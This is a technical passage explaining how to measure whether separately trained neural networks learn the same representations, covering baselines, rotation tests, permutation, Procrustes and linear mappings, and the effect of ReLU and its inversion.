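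Centring activations (subtracting each unit's mean) matters because ReLU outputs are never negative, so unrelated units can look similar without it. For example, suppose two units each output 1 for a random half of the images and 0 for the rest, independently of each other. Their correlation is 0, but their cosine similarity is 0.5 if the means are not subtracted.

The right scaling depends on the mapping. For matching, one can scale each unit to the same variance, since two units that differ only in response strength should still match. For Procrustes, the same step can ruin a perfect match, because scaling units by different amounts changes the distances between images, and no rotation can undo that. Khosla and Williams therefore centre each unit but scale the layer as a whole when they compute the Procrustes distance.

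### A floor and a ceiling

It also helps to test the procedure on a case where the answer is already known. To find a floor for the similarity score, one shuffles the images for network B, so that A's response to one image is paired with B's response to another, and repeats the whole analysis. Any similarity that remains is an artefact of the procedure.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this floor can be well above zero. For measures based on overall geometry, including Procrustes, it rises with the number of units per input, so wider networks look more alike. They recommend shuffling many times (they used 200 shuffles), taking a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescaling the observed score $s$ to

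$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

The correction lowers an observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 to 0.29. In a comparison of vision models with language models on 1,024 pairs of images and captions, it reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models, by a common geometric measure, from 0.86 to 0.45.

Any search, such as picking the best of 25 displacements or the best-matching layer of B, must be repeated on every shuffle, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues add that samples that belong together must stay together. When the samples are positions, this means shuffling whole images and keeping the positions within each image fixed, because shuffling single positions would give a floor that is too low.

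Comparing network A with an altered copy of itself gives a ceiling for the score. A one-to-one matching must recover a known reordering of the units exactly, a Procrustes fit must undo a known rotation, and a linear fit must reverse any well-behaved invertible mixing, all with a held-out score close to 1. This check would have been useful for the mapping layer of Li and colleagues. If 4,500 training steps had failed to map Net1 onto a reordered Net1, the training would have been at fault. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a noiseless copy is much easier to fit than a second network. A planted difference makes a harder test.

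#### When units rise and fall together

Shuffling the images gives a baseline score for two unrelated layers. But two layers can be related even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other. For example, if most units in both layers respond more strongly to high-contrast images, almost any unit of A will correlate with almost any unit of B. Shuffling removes this correlation too, so the baseline stays low and the shared effect of contrast looks like matching units.

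A random rotation gives a more suitable reference level here. It replaces each unit of A with a random mixture of A's units, which keeps the geometry of the layer and removes whatever was special about single units. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variances of the layer along its principal axes, the uncorrelated directions into which one can decompose its activity. The typical correlation between a unit and a random mixture of units from the same layer is about

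$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}}{\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

For random mixtures of 384 uncorrelated units with equal variance, the typical correlation is 0.05, and the best of 384 candidates reaches about 0.15. If the units are correlated, fewer directions carry most of the variance. With the equivalent of 100 equal directions, the typical correlation is 0.1, and the best candidate reaches about 0.3 by chance.

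In trained networks the level can be much higher. Kapoor and colleagues rotated one of two ResNet-50 networks trained from different seeds and repeated the one-to-one matching for every convolutional layer. The highest score in any layer was 0.739 with rotation and 0.791 without it. The unrotated score was only 2.6% higher than the rotated score in one layer but nearly three times as high in another. A raw matching score therefore provides little information about single units without the rotated score for the same layer.

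This affects how to interpret conv4's average one-to-one correlation of 0.342. Li and colleagues used all 50,000 validation images, so the chance correlations that shuffling measures would contribute only about 0.01. But if conv4's variance were spread over the equivalent of 100 directions, two representations with the same geometry but unrelated units could score nearly 0.3. Rotating one network's activations and repeating the pairing would show how much of the 0.342 comes from individual units matching.

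## Relaxing the mapping from permutation to linear

Once the measurement is sound, the first test is to allow the mapping more freedom while keeping the networks, images and scaling fixed. One fits a one-to-one matching, then a Procrustes alignment, then a linear mapping, and scores all three on the same held-out images. Each class of mapping contains the one before it, so the score can fall only through overfitting. If it rises a lot, the one-to-one matching was too simple. If it stays low for all three, both explanations are still possible.

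### Scores for cases with a known answer

Let network A have two units with uncorrelated patterns $p$ and $q$ of equal variance, and let $r$ be a third pattern that A lacks. For four versions of network B, the table gives the average correlation between B's units and their predictions from A.

| B's two units | One-to-one | Procrustes | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ and $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(p-q)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
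| $p$ and $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1 |
| $p$ and $r$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If we draw each unit as an arrow, the correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A's two arrows are at right angles, and in the second row, B's arrows are the same pair turned by 45 degrees. Turning the pair by an angle $\theta$ gives each of B's units correlations of size $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ with A's two units. The best match is weakest at 45 degrees, where both correlations have size 0.71. Procrustes alignment turns the arrows back and fits perfectly.

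In the third row, B's arrows are only 45 degrees apart. A rotation keeps A's arrows at right angles, so even the best rotation leaves each one 22.5 degrees from its match in B, and $\cos 22.5° = 0.92$. A linear mapping can combine $p$ and $q$ with any weights, so it fits exactly.

In the last row, B has $r$ where A has $q$, and no relaxation of the mapping improves the match. The average is 0.50 because one of B's units has a perfect match and the other has none. The average alone doesn't show this, so it is useful to keep the scores of single units too. It also helps to keep the scores for the two directions separate, because if B had two copies of $p$ and nothing else, A would predict B perfectly, but B would predict only half of A.

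Rotations lower one-to-one matching scores far more in wide layers than in narrow ones. When a random rotation mixes 384 uncorrelated units, the best single correlation is only about 0.15, so the best partner explains about 2% of a unit's variance. A sparse mapping with five partners per unit, about as many as Li and colleagues used in conv1, would explain about 10%, and explaining half takes nearly 50 partners. Yet Procrustes and linear mappings both score 1. A layer can therefore score very poorly under one-to-one matching, and poorly under a sparse mapping, even when it has lost no information.

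### Results for ResNet and VGG networks

Kapoor and colleagues ran this sequence layer by layer on four convolutional designs (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19). They trained two copies of each design from different seeds, for 80 passes through ImageNet or 100 through CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Their score is the correlation between one network's activations and the mapped activations of the other, averaged over five held-out folds. When a measure depended on the direction of comparison, they averaged the two directions.

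In all four designs, the linear score was the highest, the Procrustes score was slightly lower, and the permutation score was clearly lower than both. So rotation accounted for most of what one-to-one matching missed, as in the second row of the table above. The stretching and shearing that a linear mapping also allows added little.

That last gap may be a bit larger than it looks, because noise reduces the linear mapping's performance on held-out images more than the rotation's. For a layer of 384 units, a linear mapping has 147,456 free weights, while a rotation has 73,536 free angles.

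The results changed little when Kapoor and colleagues used a random position of each channel instead of the centre, or replaced ordinary correlation with rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values. A pair of ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels also gave Procrustes scores close to the linear ones. When the researchers compared every layer of one network with every layer of another, layers at similar depths matched best. Kornblith and colleagues had found this in 2019 for networks of the same design, and Kapoor and colleagues extended it to Procrustes alignment and soft matching, including between different designs.

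#### How much of the match comes from training

Even untrained networks can resemble each other because they share an architecture and receive the same images. Kapoor and colleagues therefore compared trained networks with untrained copies. Training raised the mean Procrustes score by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half, so most of the match in deeper layers comes from training.

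In the very first layers, by contrast, similarity changed little with training and sometimes fell, because even with random weights these layers compute something close to a linear function of the image.

In VGG's first layer, an extreme example, each of the 64 units receives a 3 × 3 patch in three colours, so all 64 pre-activations at a position depend on the same 27 numbers. If each network's filters span all 27 dimensions, as random filters generally do, then either network's pre-activations are an exact linear function of the other's. A perfect linear score in this layer would therefore not be evidence of learning. A high one-to-one score would be much better evidence, because we would not expect random filters to match across networks in this way.

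#### The dip in the middle of AlexNet

Li and colleagues found the poorest match in conv4 of their AlexNet copies and a slight recovery in conv5. Kapoor and colleagues found that scores on all three measures were highest in the early layers and declined with depth, with no such dip.

Conv5's closeness to the output, where both networks have to produce the same labels, does not seem to explain its recovery. VGG networks also have just three fully connected layers after their last convolutional layer, but their scores decline without a comparable recovery. The dip may be specific to AlexNet, or even to one pair of AlexNet copies, since the recovery is a rise from 0.342 to 0.385 in a single comparison. Running the newer procedure on several AlexNet pairs would show whether the dip recurs.

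The match in conv4 isn't unusually bad, either. The lowest permutation scores of the four ImageNet networks are between 0.20 and 0.29, below conv4's 0.342. The comparison is rough because the procedures differ, but it gives no reason to treat middle layers as a special problem, and depth seems to matter more.

The decline also limits how much of the mismatch a linear mapping can account for. Kapoor and colleagues describe deeper layers as still significantly aligned, with scores above 0.5, though this can't be true of every permutation score, given the minima just mentioned. A correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained. Relaxing the mapping from permutation to linear removes much of the mismatch in deep layers, but the remaining mismatch can still be large.

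### Whether single units recur

A close Procrustes fit leaves open whether single units recur. To find out, Kapoor and colleagues compared the permutation score with its value after a random rotation $Q$ of one network's activations:

$$s_{\text{perm}}(X_1, X_2) \quad\text{against}\quad s_{\text{perm}}(X_1 Q, X_2).$$

If the units were arbitrary axes, the scores with and without rotation would be about the same. Rotation should lower the score if the units are privileged axes, meaning that they recur across networks more than arbitrary directions would. The table gives the lowest and highest values over each network's convolutional layers.

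| Network and training images | Score with its own units | Score after rotation | Advantage of its own units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 | 42% to 90% |
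| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.247 to 0.752 | 0.215 to 0.689 | 6% to 51% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.254 to 0.828 | 0.242 to 0.828 | −3% to 35% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.277 to 0.769 | 0.239 to 0.661 | 6% to 64% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 0.273 to 0.758 | 0.231 to 0.684 | 2% to 35% |

Kapoor and colleagues describe the percentages as drops, but a score can't drop by 202%, so they must be relative to the rotated score.

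In every ImageNet network, each layer did better with its own units than with rotated units, so the networks share something at the level of single units. The effect is weaker on CIFAR-100, where the rotated units did slightly better in one layer of ResNet-50.

The lowest and highest values in a row may come from different layers, but they still limit how much the units can add in the worst-matched layer. In ResNet-18 on ImageNet, that layer scored 0.202 with its own units, and no layer scored below 0.154 after rotation. The units therefore added at most 0.048 there, and arbitrary axes would have given at least three quarters of the score. The layer with the 202% advantage must have scored at least 0.46, about three times the lowest possible rotated score of 0.154. The limit is looser for VGG-19, where the units could have added up to 0.121 in the worst-matched layer. Recurring units are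 thus a clear finding for some well-matched layers, but a much smaller one for the layers that match worst.

#### A floor and a ceiling for the choice of axes

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found consistent privileged axes across networks that differed in design and training objective, across the brains of different people, and between brain areas and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images. The axes are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one architecture. The researchers also report that these axes have benefits, such as fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

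De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues published their method in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 and describe it in detail in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026). It adds two things to the simple rotation test. It uses semi-matching, with strong negative correlations also counting as matches, and it scores the pairs on held-out data.

The rotation can also be applied gradually. Any rotation, in any number of dimensions, consists of turns within separate planes, each by its own angle. Multiplying all the angles by a fraction $\alpha$ gives a partial rotation $Q^\alpha$, which is no rotation at $\alpha = 0$ and the full rotation at $\alpha = 1$. If the network's own axes are privileged, the score should fall as $\alpha$ grows. A steady decline is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference between two scores.

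The other addition is a search for the rotation that maximizes the matching score. That maximum is a ceiling, and random rotations give a floor. A network's own axes are arbitrary if they score near the floor, and about as good as any axes could be if they score near the ceiling. According to de Varda and colleagues, the axes of convolutional networks score much closer to the ceiling than those of language models. That fits the idea that convolutional networks converge partly on single units, although an average over layers could still hide layers that score poorly.

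#### Why transformers differ

Kapoor and colleagues also tested vision transformers, which classify images by exchanging information between image patches instead of sliding filters over the image. They compared the vector that collects information about the whole image in each network. Procrustes and linear scores were again close together and declined with depth. But rotation did not detectably change the permutation score in any layer, so these networks seemed to share a geometry but not axes.

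This test may have missed a small effect. When De Varda and colleagues compared 12 language models on 627 sentences, a full random rotation lowered the average matching score from 0.27 to 0.25. The average drop was only 0.021, but the score fell in all 12 comparisons. With just a few vision transformers to compare, noise could easily hide an effect of that size.

Kapoor and colleagues suggest that ReLU explains much of the contrast. Suppose a rotation $Q$ maps one set of post-ReLU activations to another. They argue that $Q$ can't have negative entries because neither set has negative values. The rows of $Q$ are orthogonal, and two rows without negative entries can only be orthogonal if they never have a non-zero entry in the same column. Since $Q$ is square, each row then has exactly one non-zero entry, so $Q$ just reorders the units.

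The argument is too strong, because $Q$ has to preserve non-negativity only for activations that actually occur. If the joint activations of two units, plotted as points in a plane, all lie between 30 and 60 degrees from the first axis, rotating them by up to 30 degrees in either direction produces no negative values. If some images activate only the first unit and others only the second, any rotation produces a negative value. Non-negative activations therefore fix the axes only to the extent that units are sometimes active alone.

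Results from recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step, suggest the same thing. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* describes networks whose activity formed clusters for different parts of their tasks. With non-negative activation functions, the clusters lined up with single units. With tanh, which also gives negative values, similar clusters existed but did not line up with units, so someone who inspected only single units would have missed them.

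*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether privileged axes help a network do its task. The researchers trained 180 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and rewarded each for either matching or not matching one layer of a reference network. At every layer, the networks trained to match classified images more accurately than those trained not to, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. However, the researchers measured the match by soft matching, which depends on a layer's geometry as well as its axes. The networks trained not to match may have done worse because they had to avoid a useful geometry. Isolating the effect of the axes would require holding the Procrustes score constant.

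### The contrary result from 2018

Wang and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion seven years before Kapoor and colleagues, also using a method that allows weighted sums. Wang and colleagues call two sets of units a match if each set can predict the other to within a fraction $\epsilon$. Joining two matches always gives another match, so there is a single largest one, the *maximum match*. Their similarity score is the share of all units that belong to it. A *simple match* is one that can't be built by joining smaller matches, and the sizes of the simple matches measure how finely the correspondence between the two layers can be divided.

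For example, if A has units $p$ and $q$, and B has units $p$ and $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$, then for small $\epsilon$ the maximum match contains all four units. The two $p$ units form a simple match, and so do all four units together. But $q$ and $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ don't match on their own, because the latter also contains $p$.

Wang and colleagues trained five copies of each of several VGG and ResNet designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and averaged the similarity over all pairs of copies. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 91.1% for VGG-11 to 95.3% for ResNet-34. For each convolutional layer, they sampled activations from different images and positions, repeated this several times and averaged the results. The similarity hardly varied from pair to pair, so the low values were not caused by a single unusual pair.

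They also found very few small simple matches, even in layers near the input or output that were similar overall, and concluded that almost no unit or small group of units had a counterpart. In their view, a layer with only large simple matches has learned a different representation, at least in its details. A rotated layer is a counterexample. If B is a random rotation of A's 384 units, the only exact simple match is the largest possible one, containing all 768 units of both networks. But the two layers have identical geometry, and anything that can be linearly decoded from one can be linearly decoded from the other.

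#### Whether strictness explains the disagreement

Wang and colleagues use a pass-or-fail criterion for each unit, while Kapoor and colleagues average correlations. A unit with a mean of zero passes only if its correlation with the best weighted sum is at least $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$, which is 0.87 for $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 0.95 for $\epsilon = 0.3$. If every unit in a layer had a linear correlation of 0.7, the layer would look well aligned on an average score, but its maximum match at $\epsilon = 0.5$ would be empty. Both results could therefore be correct for the same pair of networks.

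The strictness of the mapping probably doesn't explain everything, though. Wang and colleagues also found some similarity between two untrained networks, which they attributed to the weights being drawn from the same distribution. This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero similarity of many trained layers, because Kapoor and colleagues found that scores on all three measures were higher after training.

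One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues' criterion does not centre activations. In a deep untrained network, a unit may give nearly the same positive value for every image. Any other nearly constant unit then predicts it well, even though neither distinguishes between images.

Later work, including Kornblith et al. (2019) and Williams et al. (2021), mostly replaced the yes-or-no criterion with graded measures. The 2018 result still supports the narrow conclusion that, in most convolutional layers of those networks, few units were close to an exact weighted sum of the other network's units. This is consistent with the representations converging substantially while still differing considerably, and some of the remaining difference may come from fitting linear mappings after the activation function.

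### Conclusions from the three scores

The table assumes held-out scores, enough images, and a linear fit that passes the checks on known cases.

| Pattern | What one can conclude |
|---|---|
| All three scores are high, and rotation lowers the permutation score clearly | Single units recur, and one-to-one matching is good enough |
| Procrustes and linear are high, and the permutation score is low and about the same after rotation | The networks share a geometry but not its axes, so one-to-one matching was too simple |
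| Procrustes and linear are high, and the permutation score lies between its rotated value and theirs | Some units recur, or many recur in part; the scores of single units can tell which |
| Linear is high and Procrustes is clearly lower | The content is shared, but the networks give its parts different strengths or mix them by more than a rotation |
| Linear is high in one direction only | One network's layer contains the other's content and something more |
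| All three scores are low | Linear mappings don't remove the mismatch, and either explanation could still be right |

Early convolutional layers often come close to the first pattern, though the linear score is weak evidence in the first layer. Deeper layers mostly combine the third pattern with the last. Rotation accounts for much of the gap between their permutation and linear scores, but the linear score is still well below 1. The extent to which single units recur varies considerably between layers. This mixed result supports the explanation that the mapping was too simple for the part that the linear mapping recovers, and leaves the question open for the rest.

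## Allowing for the activation function and other nonlinear mappings

In deep layers, even a linear mapping leaves much of the variance unexplained. The networks may still have learned the same things, because a linear mapping can fail between two layers that computed the same patterns. One cause is the activation function. Suppose the pre-activation of a unit in network B is the sum of the pre-activations of two units in network A, which are 2 and −1 on some image. B's unit has a pre-activation of 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. But ReLU turns A's values into 2 and 0, so their sum is now 2 and no longer matches B's unit.

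### How much of a linear match ReLU removes

The size of this effect can be worked out for an idealised case. Let network A have $n$ units whose pre-activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. One unit in network B is an equal mix of them:

$$b = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Before ReLU, a linear mapping with all weights equal to $1/\sqrt{n}$ predicts $b$ perfectly. After ReLU, A's units have the values $\max(a_i, 0)$, and the task is to predict $\max(b, 0)$ from a weighted sum of them. A's units are independent, so the share of variance that the best weighted sum explains is the total of the shares that each unit explains alone, and each share is the unit's squared correlation with $\max(b, 0)$. Before ReLU, each $a_i$ has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $b$, so we need the correlation between two normal variables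 after ReLU, given their correlation $\rho$ before it.

A normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 has a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ after ReLU. Its mean square is $1/2$, half of what it was, so its variance is $1/2 - 1/(2\pi)$, or about 0.34. The harder part is the average product of two such variables, $u$ and $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(u,0)\max(v,0)\big] = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)}{2\pi}.$$

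Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, use this formula to describe very wide networks with random weights, and *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, works through the integral step by step. Subtracting the product of the two means, $1/(2\pi)$, gives the covariance, and dividing by the variance gives the correlation after ReLU:

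$$r(\rho) = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho) - 1}{\pi - 1}.$$

The linear mapping therefore explains a share $R^2 = n\, r(1/\sqrt{n})^2$ of the variance of B's unit. For $n = 2$, the correlation with each of A's units falls from 0.71 to 0.64, so $R^2 = 2 \times 0.64^2 = 0.82$.

| Units in the mix | Correlation with each, before ReLU | Correlation with each, after ReLU | Linear $R^2$ before ReLU | Linear $R^2$ after ReLU |
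|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.57 |
| very many | near 0 | near 0 | 1 | 0.54 |

The last value arises because, for small $\rho$, the correlation after ReLU is close to $\rho$ times $\pi/(2(\pi-1))$, which is about 0.73. Squaring this factor gives 0.54.

A linear mapping explains 73% of the variance of $b$ if only A's units go through ReLU, and also 73% if only B's unit does and the mapping starts from A's pre-activations. When both go through ReLU and the mix is large, the two fractions multiply to $0.73 \times 0.73 = 0.54$. So a mapping that corrects for the activation function in only one network will recover only part of the match.

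A linear mapping can explain more than this in real layers, because their units are not independent. Suppose that for each pattern, A had a second unit with the opposite sign (say, one for edges from dark to light and another for edges from light to dark). Subtracting one output from the other would recover the full pre-activation. This would remove the loss on A's side, and the linear mapping would explain at least 73%.

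#### Units that are rarely active

The units in the example are active for half of all inputs, but many units in trained networks are active much less often. A negative constant in the pre-activation has this effect, since it pushes most values below zero. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the mean and variance of a unit after ReLU for this case, and the terms of a series for the covariance of two units. For weakly correlated units the first term is enough, and it equals $p^2\rho$, where $p$ is the share of inputs for which each unit is active. With $V$ for the variance after ReLU, the linear $R^2$ for a very large mix is then $(p^2/V)^2$. For $p = 0.5$ this is 0.54, as before, and it falls quickly as the units become less active:

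| Inputs for which a unit is active | Linear, 2 units in the mix | Linear, 10 units | Linear, very many | Best possible mapping, very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

When units are active for one input in ten, a linear mapping could explain as little as 7% of the variance, even though the two layers match perfectly before ReLU. A researcher who saw only the 7% would probably conclude that the networks had learned different representations.

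The last column shows the best that any function of A's outputs could achieve, however complicated. It stays well below 1 because ReLU can't be inverted. An output of zero means that the pre-activation was negative, but B's unit depends on how negative it was. The two layers computed the same patterns, but ReLU then removed different parts of them, so A's outputs lack some of the information in B's outputs, and no mapping can recover it. Whether this counts as convergence depends on whether one compares the layers before or after ReLU, and it is worth doing both.

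### The zippering effect

Sagastuy-Brena, Thobani and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling inter-animal variability*, looked for ways to compare artificial networks with brains, using copies of a network trained from different seeds as stand-ins for individual mice. The network was a version of AlexNet, trained without labels, that served as a model of the mouse visual cortex. They fitted mappings between six pairs of copies on 8,000 images and scored them on held-out images. Ridge regression did much better on activations taken before ReLU than on those taken after it. They concluded that the networks were far more similar than their post-ReLU activations suggested, because ReLU masks the similarity by making activations sparse.

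They also tried a mapping designed for sparse outputs. It first predicts whether a unit of B is zero, then uses ridge regression only for the nonzero values. This was the best mapping for post-activations, but it beat ordinary ridge regression only slightly. A small gain is to be expected, since the mapping allows for ReLU in network B but not for the values that ReLU has already removed from network A.

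Thobani and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with an activation function that can be inverted. They replaced ReLU in the same design with softplus,

$$\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \ln(1 + e^z),$$

which is close to $z$ for large positive values and close to zero for large negative ones, but never quite reaches zero. To imitate the irregular firing of neurons, they also added noise after each softplus, with a variance equal to its mean. The networks learned from images of 64 × 64 pixels by contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered versions of the same image without using any labels. They did as well as the ReLU versions, both on this task and when tested on ImageNet categories.

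The researchers compared the networks' responses to 10,000 ImageNet images, using 80% for fitting and 20% for testing. They used only the units at the centre of the image, took the $R^2$ of the median unit in each layer, and averaged it over both directions of the mapping and all pairs of networks. Ridge regression predicted post-activations only moderately well, particularly in the intermediate layers, but the pre-activations were close to linearly related in all layers.

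Two networks therefore nearly match, up to a linear mapping, after a layer applies its weights, match less well after it applies the activation function, and match again after the next layer applies its weights. Thobani and colleagues call this the *zippering effect*. The match can return because the next layer receives only certain weighted sums of the post-activations, and these sums can agree even if many of the single units don't. Yamins and Nayebi have since proved a related result for idealised networks.

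This is good evidence that a linear fit after the activation function can be poor because the mapping is too simple. If the networks had learned different patterns in the intermediate layers, the pre-activations of those layers should have been hard to predict too.

However, a median doesn't show how poorly the worse half of the units fit, so a layer could score well even if a sizeable minority of its units had no match. A good fit before the activation function also includes variation that the next layer never receives. In the idealised case above, if a unit is active for 10% of inputs, a linear function of its output explains only about 27% of the variance of its pre-activation. A mapping could therefore get most of its score from predicting how far below zero the unit is.

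To rule this out, one can map the pre-activations, apply the activation function to the result, and score the prediction against B's outputs. Under the same assumptions as before, a mapping that explains 90% of the variance before ReLU can still explain 87% after it for units active half the time, and about 79% for units active 10% of the time. A much larger drop would suggest the mapping had mostly predicted the part that ReLU removes.

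#### Undoing the activation function

Researchers can't always record pre-activations. In animals, for example, firing rates are much easier to measure than the summed inputs to a neuron. Thobani and colleagues therefore designed a mapping that starts and ends with post-activations, the *zippering transform*. It has three steps:

1. Invert the softplus in network A, using $\mathrm{softplus}^{-1}(y) = \ln(e^y - 1)$, to recover A's pre-activations.
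2. Take a weighted sum of these to predict the pre-activation of a unit in network B.
3. Apply softplus again to turn this into a prediction of the unit's output.

The researchers fitted the weights so that the final output, after step 3, was as close as possible to B's actual output. They knew the activation function exactly and did not have to fit it, so the transform has no more free weights than a linear mapping. Yet it predicted post-activations substantially better than ridge regression. Extra flexibility can't explain the improvement, which makes it more convincing than a similar gain from a larger nonlinear mapping. The transform also still separated the different layers of the network from one another.

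Noise limits how well step 1 works. The networks multiply the softplus output by 100 before adding the noise, so an output of 0.01 becomes a value with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single run therefore gives little information about the pre-activation. Thobani and colleagues averaged 50 runs, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.14 and lets them recover a pre-activation of −4.6 to within roughly 0.14. Much more negative values still can't be recovered, but ReLU would lose far more information because it outputs zero for every negative value.

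When the activation function is unknown, another version of the transform replaces step 1 with a power transformation that makes each unit's responses closer to a normal distribution, and uses an exponential in step 3. This version also beat linear regression, but by less than the exact version did.

How accurately the mapping recovers A's pre-activations also matters, as an earlier paper by the same group shows. *Predictivity and specificity for model-brain alignment methods* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2024) compared two mappings that both applied softplus on B's side. One approximately inverted A's activation function, and the other started from A's true pre-activations. Both did better than ridge regression on post-activations, and the one that used the true pre-activations did best.

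#### Comparison with a more flexible mapping

To test whether a more complicated mapping would do better, Thobani and colleagues trained a seven-layer neural network to predict one copy's post-activations from the other's. They trained it on a million response patterns, compared with the 8,000 used to fit the other mappings, but it did not predict substantially better than the zippering transform.

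They treat this as an estimate of the highest score that any mapping could reach. It is only a lower limit, since a seven-layer network may fail to find the best mapping even with a million examples. But two very different methods reached about the same score, which would be a coincidence if a much better mapping existed. For these networks, the activation function therefore accounts for most of the improvement that a nonlinear mapping can make over a linear one. Whatever remains unexplained is either noise or a difference between the networks that the seven-layer network couldn't account for.

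### An earlier attempt with several nonlinear layers

Li and colleagues (2015) suggested that mappings with several hidden layers might do better in conv3 to conv5. Liang, Li and colleagues tried such mappings in *Knowledge Consistency Between Neural Networks and Beyond* (2019). They measured how many nonlinear layers a mapping needs to reconstruct one network's features from the other's, but did not model the networks' activation function.

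Their mapping is a small network with several branches. With $x$ for the features of network A and at most two nonlinear layers, it can be written as

$$\hat{x}^* = W_0\big[x + p_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tilde h_1)\big], \qquad h_1 = W_1\big[x + p_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tilde h_2)\big], \qquad h_2 = W_2\,x,$$

where $\hat{x}^*$ is the prediction of B's features $x^*$, and the tilde means that each value has been divided by its standard deviation. If $p_1$ is zero, only the linear part $W_0 x$ remains. If $p_1$ is not zero but $p_2$ is, the mapping adds a part that passes through one ReLU, and if neither is zero, it also adds a part that passes through two.

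Without further restrictions, the nonlinear branches could take over work that the linear branch can do. Liang and colleagues therefore trained the mapping to minimise

$$\lVert \hat{x}^* - x^* \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(p_1^2 + p_2^2).$$

The second term penalises the nonlinear branches but not the linear one, so the mapping uses a nonlinear branch only where it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. The fitted mapping splits B's features into a linear part, a part that needs one nonlinear layer, a part that needs two, and a remainder that it failed to reconstruct. Liang and colleagues call the remainder's share of the variance the *instability* of learning.

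They measured it for networks trained from different random starting weights on CUB200-2011, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. The last column of the table below shows the instability they reported. The other shares are derived from the variances they published for each part, and are approximate because the parts may be correlated.

| Layer | Linear part | One nonlinear layer | Two nonlinear layers | Not reconstructed |
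|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, conv4 | 82% | 8% | 1% | 9% |
| AlexNet, conv5 | 69% | 12% | 7% | 12% |
| VGG-16, conv4-3 | 81% | 5% | 2% | 12% |
| VGG-16, conv5-3 | 78% | 3% | under 1% | 20% |
| ResNet-34, last convolutional layer | 19% | 3% | 1% | 78% |

In AlexNet and VGG-16, the linear part accounted for by far the largest share of the variance, and nonlinear layers added between 3% and 19%. The result for conv4 differs sharply from that of Li and colleagues, whose best penalised mapping explained about 15% of the variance in the same layer of AlexNet. Conv4 was also slightly more stable than conv5 here, whereas it had the worst matches of any layer in their 2015 study.

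This does not correct the 2015 result, because the networks learned to classify birds from a dataset far smaller than ImageNet, and their features may have been simpler and easier to predict. A mapping with several layers can also overfit on so few images, so the shares are convincing only to the extent that they hold on images not used for fitting. The nonlinear shares cannot be compared between designs, because a stronger penalty $\lambda$ pushes more of the reconstruction into the linear part, and $\lambda$ was 8 for AlexNet and 0.1 for the other networks.

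The ResNet-34 result is hard to interpret. Instability was 78% for networks trained on the same images, but 28% for networks trained on separate halves of the dataset. Liang and colleagues suggest that deep networks overfit when they have too little training data, and so learn different things from different starting weights. If so, instability should have been higher for the networks trained on separate halves, which had less data and no images in common. For the AlexNet and VGG-16 layers, the two comparisons gave similar values. Perhaps one of the ResNet mappings trained badly, or results varied a lot between pairs of networks. Either way, the 78% is weak evidence of non-convergence.

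They also tested whether the nonlinear parts mattered for classification. They replaced one network's features with the part they could reconstruct from another copy, and retrained the layers above. In ResNet-18, the two original networks had accuracies of 34.7% and 35.0% after the same retraining, and the linear part alone reached 38.2%. Adding the nonlinear parts also gave 38.2%. Across the five layers tested this way, adding them never changed the accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. The part that the copies did not share seems to have been mostly noise for classifying birds, and the part that only a nonlinear mapping could reconstruct contributed little.

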